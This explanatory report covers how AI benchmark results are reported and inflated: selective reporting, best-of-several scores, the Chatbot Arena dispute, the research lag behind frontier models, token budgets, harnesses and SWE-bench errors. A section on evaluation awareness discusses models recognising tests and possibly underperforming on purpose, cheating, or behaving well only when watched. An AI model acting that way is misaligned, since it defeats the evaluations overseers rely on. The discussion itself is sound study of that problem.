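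None of this proves that developers were hiding bad results. Some of the models generate images, audio or video, which require different tests, and a developer has little reason to keep announcing scores on a test that has become too easy. The researchers also left out system cards, so a score missing from an announcement may be in a longer document published the same day. But when each announcement uses a different set of benchmarks, readers are unlikely to notice that a poor result is missing.

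Suppose two models are equally capable overall, but each is better at some things. The differences between their benchmark scores follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Both developers run the same 20 benchmarks, and each announces only the ones on which its own model leads. Each announcement will show that developer's model ahead by an average of about 3.2 points. Both announcements are accurate, and an outsider could reproduce every score in them.

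The scores that developers give for their competitors' models may not be comparable with their own. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers had rerun the competing models under the same conditions as their own in only eight of the reports. In another 22, they had copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports. A copied score can be accurate and still make the comparison unfair, for example if the competitor's model was tested with a weaker harness.

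It is harder to tell how much selection distorts the overall picture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for this by estimating models' general capabilities twice, once from nine benchmarks that AI companies appeared to optimise for and once from ten that they didn't appear to target. If companies were choosing flattering benchmarks, their models should look better on the first set. The study found no statistically significant evidence of this, though a test with only 19 benchmarks could miss a modest effect.

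*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) instead simulated the effect of selective reporting. The researchers took known scores for 30 models, hid three quarters of the scores and ranked the models using the rest. When they hid scores at random, models moved by an average of 3.7 places from their positions in the full ranking. When they made high scores much more likely to be kept, the average rose to 5 places with the same amount of data. This shows that strong selection would make rankings less accurate, but not how strong selection is in practice.

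Readers can't easily fill that gap by using statistics to estimate the missing scores from the published ones. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied a method from economics that estimates how missing results differ from reported ones. The method works best with a factor that affects whether a score is published but not the score itself, such as a journal's page limit. The researchers had no such factor for public benchmark tables. Eight of their 13 attempts produced estimates at the extreme end of the possible range, a sign that the method has failed, and some of the others pointed in opposite directions.

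### Reporting the best of several attempts

Choosing the version of a model with the highest score exaggerates that score, just as announcing the best of ten runs did in the earlier example. By the end of development, a company often has several versions to choose from for release. Suppose it has *k* equally good versions, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the company reports the highest score, the expected exaggeration in points is 2.5 times the average maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution.

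| Versions tested (*k*) | Average maximum of *k* draws | Expected exaggeration (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.7 |

Most of the exaggeration comes from the first few versions. Going from one version to five adds 2.9 points, while going from ten to twenty adds less than 1, so a rule that limited developers to ten versions would achieve little. Averaging 16 independent runs per version would help more. It would reduce the error from 2.5 points to about 0.6, and the exaggeration from choosing the best of ten from 3.8 points to about 1. The developer could also retest the chosen version and publish only the new score. This would remove the exaggeration on average, because the luck that raised the version's original score wouldn't carry over.

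Choosing the best of five scores would be expected to exaggerate a result by 2.9 points, which would not have been statistically significant for any single model in the GPQA comparison. But if all seven developers who reported their own scores had done this, their average excess should have been close to 2.9 points. It was only 1.1, so it is unlikely that they all did. Choosing the better of two scores would fit the data well, but so would small differences in prompts or no exaggeration.

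A developer can select a flattering score without meaning to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Their scores depend on how the prompt is worded, and most models' published scores were higher than their median across a range of plausible prompts. The developers may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development. Anyone who used the same prompt could reproduce that score, but a customer who wrote a different one should expect a lower score.

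Luck explains less of the gain when some versions are better than others. Suppose that the versions' true abilities also vary, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The highest-scoring of the ten versions will now score about 5.4 points above the average version. Half of the variation in scores comes from real differences in ability, so about 2.7 of those points will be real improvement and the other 2.7 will be luck. Testing ten versions has given the company a better model, but its published score is about 2.7 points too high.

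### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

This mixture of improvement and luck was central to a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before publishing a score for one of them. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

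To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site's operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places in each case.

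In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the site's operator, argued that the difference between the identical copies' scores was statistical noise because the scores were within each other's margins of error. It also objected to a simulation suggesting that private testing could raise a score by 100 points, saying the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. LMArena's analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes came in.

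LMArena's criticism of the simulation seems fair. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since its summary gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. But the point about noise doesn't refute the paper, because a developer that publishes the best of several scores is exploiting noise. The margins of error for the identical copies were about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, as is usual, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes per version would reduce this excess.

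Later votes reduce the exaggeration. If the site counts early and later votes equally, the exaggeration halves once there are as many later votes as early ones, and falls to a tenth once there are nine times as many. Discarding the early votes would remove it immediately.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the site favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few developers. LMArena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. An earlier version of the rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, did allow anonymous tests of unreleased models. But in its response to the paper, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several versions, which suggests that the old rules weren't clear on this point. Both sides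 had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena was defending its own ranking and many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which, as they disclosed, competes with the companies they criticised and had its own models on the site.

Developers can also use the site's conversations to train their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not apply to the site itself.

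The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it introduced a "preliminary" tag in September 2025 for models that developers had tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the model has received enough new votes. LMArena had first promised a narrower rule, under which it would label scores only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

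Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions of a model, see the results privately and withdraw any version. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every result and limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Under the current rules, readers can see that a developer tested a model before release, but not how many others it tested and rejected.

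Sometimes a published score belongs to a different model from the one the public gets. In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked on Chatbot Arena was experimental. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then added the publicly available version to the site. However, outsiders could roughly reproduce Meta's GPQA Diamond score for Llama 4 Maverick, which was within the margin of error of the independent result.

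OpenAI's o3 model raised a similar problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning benchmarks, tested o3 before its release. *Nobody's perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks* reports that the foundation later said the public o3 was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested.

Arena now has a rule against such substitutions. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a ranking for a model available on the site before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until Arena can retest it. Outsiders can help enforce this rule by testing the released model, but they still need the developer to tell them how many versions it tried.

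## How far behind the best models is academic research?

University researchers have less reason than developers to make a model look good, but many test models that newer ones have already overtaken. At the time of testing, the typical model is probably three months to a year behind the public frontier. The range is wide because few papers say when the tests took place.

### The Frontier Lag audit

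In *Frontier Lag*, the largest study of this lag, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidate papers, they kept the 18,574 that measured how well at least one named model did an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They used a DeepSeek model to extract each paper's details, mostly from abstracts, and two people coded a sample by hand to check the results.

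The researchers define the *publication elicitation gap* as the difference between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reasonable reader would think it was about. They measured part of this gap with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. They subtracted the score of the best model in the paper from the score of the public frontier at the time of the test.

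The median gap across the 12,668 papers with enough data was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, differ by about 8 points. About 17% of the papers tested the frontier model itself.

The gap also widened by an average of 4.07 points per year of publication. According to the audit, the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so the models in papers improved at roughly two thirds of the frontier's pace. But the median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers published in 2023 to 2.21 for those from 2024, then rose to 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards. In 2023, researchers most often tested GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 was already available. By 2024, they usually tested GPT-4, and the frontier had barely moved, so the typical paper almost caught up. GPT-4 was still the most common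 choice in the third quarter of 2025, when it was more than two years old and far behind the frontier.

Old models explain only part of the gap. Researchers also test cheaper versions of the best models, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. In 4,014 papers, a stronger model from the same family was already available and had come out within 90 days of the tested one. The median difference between the two was 12.63 points, but that figure depends on a single release date. In 2,588 of these papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the audit's data are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which makes the interval 91 days, excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54.

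Unreported settings are the remaining component of the gap, and ECI points don't capture them. Many recent models have an optional reasoning mode that works through a problem at length before answering. Among papers that tested such a model, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether that mode was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, only 5.6% of full texts reported whether the model had any. When a paper omits these settings, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the way the researchers set it up.

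### Converting the gap into months

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. At that rate, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress.

A paper's lag behind the frontier is the time since the frontier was at the tested model's level, which can be very different from the model's age. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Mini in March 2026, twelve days after the much stronger GPT-5.4 Pro. Mini scores 149.3 and Pro scores 158.6, so a paper that tested Mini on its release day would already have been about eight months behind. GPT-5 had actually passed Mini's score seven months earlier.

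The conversion doesn't work for older papers, because the frontier rose by only about 6 points a year before September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 10.45 points would represent 21 months. The slower rate can also mislead. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 13 points less than the original GPT-4, which would put it more than two years behind at that rate, but GPT-4 came out only three months earlier.

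Nine months is a rough figure because the median gap of 10.45 points includes many papers from the slower period. The conversion suits papers from 2025 onwards much better, and their median gap of 14.01 points corresponds to a year.

### When did the tests take place?

All these figures depend on when researchers ran their tests, and only 18.4% of the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor checked included the testing date. For the other papers, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They also tried other delays.

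| Assumed delay between test and publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Months, at 14 points a year | Widening per year (ECI points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.84 | 12.7 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 10.8 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 9.0 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 6.6 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 3.3 | 1.83 |

A longer delay between testing and publication means the test happened earlier, when the best models scored lower, so the gap is smaller. Among the 746 papers that stated their test date and had the necessary scores, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months.

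One explanation is that 180 days is too short. It is roughly the usual time from submission to publication, and excludes the time researchers spend analysing their results and writing them up. If the true delay is closer to a year, the median for all papers would be 3.83 points, almost the same as for dated papers.

The dated papers may also be unusual, because researchers who record the date may take more care to use a recent model. About 28% of medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of programming papers. The full texts the audit could obtain also came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the typical 2024 paper was close to the frontier.

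Applying the 180-day rule to the 746 papers, ignoring the dates in them, would help to separate these explanations. A median gap of about 10 points would mean that the rule exaggerates the lag, while a gap of about 3.5 would mean that the dated papers are more up to date than the rest. Until someone runs this test, there is good reason to think that the true gap at the time of testing is less than nine months, because the rule leaves out the time spent writing up.

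The rule also makes it hard to compare journals with preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. The median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints on arXiv, the main preprint site in computer science. But authors can post a preprint within days of finishing it, so a 180-day delay is probably too long for preprints and too short for journals, and the real difference is likely smaller.

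The audit also assumed that GPT-3.5 Turbo was the model tested in about 1,900 papers that specify only "ChatGPT". In 189 cases the full text named the actual OpenAI model, and the assumption had overstated the gap in 119 of them and understated it in none. Leaving out every paper that mentions ChatGPT without a version lowers the overall median to 7.49 points. If those papers had all tested the best model that ChatGPT offered at the time, the median would be 2.21 points.

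The gap stays above zero under all of these assumptions, but this is weak support for the audit. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that a positive gap was almost guaranteed, because the public models researchers test can hardly be better than the best one.

The test date matters a lot for judging researchers' choice of models, but less to readers, who need to know how far behind the model is when they read the paper. The first row of the table gives roughly the gap at publication. That gap is about 15 points, or a year, even if the researchers used the best model available when they ran their tests. After publication, the gap grows by more than a point a month.

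### Conclusions about "AI"

A sound study of GPT-4o mini can still mislead people if its abstract says that "AI" can't diagnose patients. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested. The DeepSeek model put only about 42% of abstracts in this category, but it missed about a quarter of those the human coders included, so Gringras and Salahshoor adjusted the figure upwards. The odds of an abstract generalising in this way rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

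Some of these general claims may be justified. A paper that tests ten leading models from different companies has a much better basis for a general claim about AI than one that tests a single cheap model, but the audit counts both the same way.

VERSIO-AI is a proposed 13-item checklist for reporting which AI model a study used and how. It covers the exact model version, how and when researchers used it, why they chose it over its siblings, and settings such as reasoning effort, tools and prompts. It also covers whether the conclusion matches the evidence. Journals would reject a paper without review if it left out any of three items, which would take about two sentences to report: the model version, the kind of capability the paper claims to measure (such as that of the frontier), and whether reasoning was on.

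These essential items don't include the test date, although a separate specification of the same checklist makes both the date and the model version essential. Requiring the date seems better, because if every paper had reported it, nobody would need to argue over whether the median gap is 3.5 points or 10.45.

Better reporting would show readers the gap but would not close it. Gringras and Salahshoor also want funders to pay for access to the best models, because cost may be one reason researchers use weaker ones. They did not measure how much cost contributes.

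### Do older models make AI look worse than it is?

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say which conclusions would change with a better model.

The audit also tested whether papers with negative conclusions about AI were further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, as they should be if old models were responsible for much of the bad news. It found no evidence that they were. Papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away.

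This doesn't prove that the choice of model is harmless, because different papers address different questions. Results depend on the difficulty of the task as well as the model, so an old model can get a positive result on an easy task while a new one gets a negative result on a hard task. Measuring the effect of the model alone would require giving old and new models the same tasks.

Old failures also deserve less weight than old successes. A much stronger model from 2026 can probably do almost everything a 2024 model could, unless its safeguards stop it, but it may also do much that the older one couldn't. People who judge the best models by older papers are therefore more likely to underestimate the models than overestimate them, even if papers reporting failures lag no more than papers reporting successes.

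### Rigour and currency in medical research

The trade-off between careful and current research is easiest to see in medicine. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 records in PubMed, a database of medical papers. They measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a study to the study's publication. The mean rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in mid-2026. This is the model's age at publication, so it is not directly comparable with a gap in capability at the time of testing.

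Some of the increase in lag was automatic, because once a developer stops updating a model family, studies of that family fall another quarter behind every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It grew by 0.329, so moving to newer models offset about 56% of the expected growth.

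Randomised trials were further behind than any other kind of original study. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, while the median preprint tested one three months old. After adjusting for publication date, trials used models an estimated 4.62 quarters older than those in other studies that collected data. A different statistical method reduced that to 1.57 quarters, which was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The study also groups "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, so a trial whose abstract doesn't name a version can appear to have used an older model than it did. Only half of the trials that named a model specified a version in the title or abstract.

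Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials lag behind the best models mainly because of which models researchers choose to study, rather than because trials take a long time. They note that 62% of trials studied a model family that its developer no longer updates, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other research.

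Their evidence doesn't rule out slow research as the cause. A trial that started with GPT-3.5 in early 2023 may have used a model that was current then but became obsolete during the trial. The comparison among updated model families includes only 22 trials, and it dates each family by its latest release before the study came out. A trial that used the first version of GPT-4 would count as a test of whichever GPT-4 was newest at publication, which hides much of the delay the comparison is meant to detect.

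Randomized trials are still worth running because they can measure things that quick benchmarks can't, such as whether doctors make better decisions with a model than without one, or whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. Slow independent research also has political value. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, law professor Julia Powles argues that it is needed because the only checks on AI development are inside the companies themselves.

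Researchers could make trials more current by choosing the newest model when they register the study, or by designing the trial to allow a switch to a newer model partway through. Switching makes the estimate for each model less precise, though. If a trial with 400 participants switches models halfway, it has only 200 for each, and the random error in each estimate is about 1.4 times as large as it would be with all 400.

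### Which findings expire with the model?

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026, including preprints. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days when the study came out. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, though three preprints released on the same day in July 2026 used models between 455 and 722 days old. Some findings stay useful long after the model is obsolete. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so the figures don't describe the field as a whole, and no second person checked the coding.

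The paper is more useful for its distinction between a model's age and a claim's lifespan than for its averages. Iacono proposes four kinds of claim. The examples below are illustrative.

| Kind of claim | Example | When to check it again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability or ranking | "Models can't fix most of these software faults" | After the next major model |
| Behaviour of a product | "The chatbot refuses questions about explosives" | When the company changes the product, even if the model stays the same |
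| Pattern of errors | "The model invents sources when it finds none" | When a new model might work differently; the pattern can last even as scores rise |
| Effect on people and institutions | "Students check fewer facts when they use a chatbot" | Less often, unless the effect depends on how good the model is |

Claims about AI capabilities can quickly become outdated. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved 33.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the software benchmark SWE-bench. It reported 74.9% for GPT-5, released 15 months later. The test conditions differed, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but anyone still relying on the GPT-4o result would badly underestimate GPT-5.

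Some of a study's findings can go out of date sooner than others. Axios describes research from Oxford that found AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how they asked their questions. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By the time Axios covered the study, ChatGPT was using GPT-5.2, which scores about 24 ECI points higher than GPT-4o, so the error rate is probably out of date. The finding about how people ask questions may well hold for longer, although a better model could make up for a vague question by asking for more detail.

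Iacono recommends that authors put the model and date in the claim itself, for example "GPT-4o achieved 68% in September 2024" instead of "language models achieve 68%". When a conclusion is important and likely to change, they should also plan to rerun a small set of cases on a newer model. Only three of the 40 studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model.

Iacono suggests including difficult cases and important failures in that set, but rerunning only the failures would exaggerate progress. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and its errors are random, it will get about 20 wrong. If researchers give the same model those 20 questions again, it will answer about 16 correctly. They should therefore also rerun the old model, if it is still available, or include a random sample of the original questions.

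## Does a published test show the most a model can do?

An accurate score usually doesn't show the most a current model can do. Every score depends on a particular harness, computing budget and scoring rule, and changing any of these could change the score. On long tasks such as hacking or advanced mathematics, published scores tend to understate a model's ability, because testers stop the model too early or give it poor tools. On older public benchmarks, the model may have seen the answers, which would make it look better than it is.

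### Larger computing budgets

Testers limit how many tokens a model can use on each task, partly to control costs. A model that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was close to a solution.

Until late 2025, a larger token budget made little difference in cyber tests, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes tests AISI ran with Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million.

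The average attempt at the 50-million limit cost around $10 and none cost more than $60, which a criminal group could easily afford. Testers pay for many tasks and several attempts at each, so they have more reason than an attacker to keep the limit low.

The benefit of a larger inference budget varies a lot between subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of six Anthropic and OpenAI models at the usual published budget and at a larger one, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

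| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

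The two large gains are rough averages, because some models gained much more than others. The FrontierMath test also had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means that models solved about 1.4 more problems on average.

The gains on the software benchmarks are small because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks, but it starts from 1 million tokens. HealthBench's usual budget is only 16,000 tokens, but all six models stopped improving within it. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

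McFadyen and colleagues also gave the models help that many users wouldn't have. A model could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt and needed only one to be correct. In half of the attempts, the model learned after each answer whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A hacker would have similar feedback, because they can see whether an attack worked. But a scientist with an unsolved problem has nobody to mark the model's answers, so this kind of test could overstate how well the model would do on that problem.

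### Time horizons

Computing budgets have a particularly large effect on *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work for ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) also makes this point. To estimate a time horizon, testers give the model tasks of many lengths, fit a curve to its success rates, and find the length at which the curve crosses the given rate.

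AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's horizon. For example, AISI estimates that The Last Ones, one of its simulated company networks, would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

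When AISI raised the budget for its shorter cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14. Progress also looked faster, because newer models benefited more from the extra tokens. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

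AISI still publishes results with the 2.5-million limit, partly for comparability and partly because models succeed so often without it that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Results from larger budgets are still more useful for judging how dangerous a model could be.

A reader can often tell whether a test's token budget was too small. If the score was still rising when the tokens ran out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. In an earlier study of two simulated networks, AISI increased the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and scores rose by up to 59% with no sign of levelling off. A score that has levelled off is closer to the model's limit, although a better harness might still raise it.

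### Different harnesses

Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. In February 2026, it upgraded its own harness and token limits for that benchmark. Scores improved significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, so its default chart now leaves out the older results. Readers could otherwise have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for an improvement in the models.

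Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests the same models with more than one harness. After they accounted for cost and for differences between benchmarks, the choice of harness explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In the most extreme cases, a specialised harness achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

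This doesn't mean harnesses matter more than models in general. Most of the data compare a harness built for one benchmark with a single general-purpose harness, and a better general-purpose one would have narrowed the difference. Some specialised harnesses may also work well only on their own benchmark. But the same change of harness helped some models and hurt others, so testing every model with the same harness doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

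### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and goals, and its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

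The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, which are for games that the foundation doesn't fully publish.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

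Both 62.7% and 99.9% are defensible scores for Astra. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because the standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. The 99.9% score is closer to the most that Astra can do, and it is also relevant to customers, since any developer can use the same memory features. Choosing the best setting barely inflates that score, because even the worst result with those features was 96.7%.

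OpenAI used the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement. Many readers then saw it next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Comparisons with competitors can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, but TNW reports that it completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Someone who compared Opus 5's 30.2% with Astra's 99.9% would greatly overestimate the difference between the models.

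A score of 99.9% can also understate a model's ability, because even a more capable model could barely score higher. The score doesn't show how much harder the games would have to be before Astra failed, or whether Astra would do as well outside the games, which have fixed rules and goals. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

### Refusals and models that recognise a test

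If testers leave a model's safeguards on, a refusal can look like inability. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 60 of the other 80 correctly. Its score is 60%, but it correctly answered 75% of the questions it attempted. If the 20 questions were no harder than the rest, 75% is a better estimate of its ability. A reader can make this correction only if the report lists refusals separately.

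Developers can avoid the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, without refusal training. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how eight developers elicited their models' abilities. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions in tests related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI also used them but didn't say in which tests. Five developers, including Meta and xAI, mentioned no elicitation methods. Helpful-only scores are the right ones for judging ability, but they overstate what an ordinary user can get from the released product.

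Another possible problem is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. A model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than those companies' older ones.

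The researchers asked models directly, so models may notice tests less often when nobody asks. The study also didn't measure what models do once they recognise a test. Li and colleagues point out that recognising a test could lower a model's score, if it deliberately performs badly, or raise it, if it uses that knowledge to cheat.

The evidence on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a model was well behaved because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which examined 37 open models, argues that different tests of awareness measure different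 things, so a single awareness score may not be very informative.

Evaluation awareness casts more doubt on findings about a model's behaviour than on findings about its ability. A model can behave well only because it recognises a test, but recognising a test doesn't help it solve a hard problem unless it also finds a way to cheat. Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities deserve more suspicion, because a model could get them by holding back.

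### Errors in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that human engineers have already fixed. A model solves a problem if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created this subset of SWE-bench in 2024 to exclude faulty problems, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark contained errors that could make scores too high or too low.

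OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. A correct fix could still fail, most often because the hidden tests required a particular detail, such as a function name, that the problem description didn't mention. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

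The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, which is already more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5–10% had errors. If correct fixes always failed on those 82 problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. With so little room left, the slow rise in the best score, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, is weak evidence that models had nearly stopped improving.

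Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. The benchmark's problems come from public code that many developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. This shows that all three were trained on part of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much.

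GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning contained information about the parameter from the software's release notes. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 only because its training data included the answers, contamination on these problems alone raised its overall score by 6.2 points. Contamination may also have raised its score on other problems, and nobody knows whether the total gain is larger or smaller than the loss from faulty tests.

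### Private and public benchmarks

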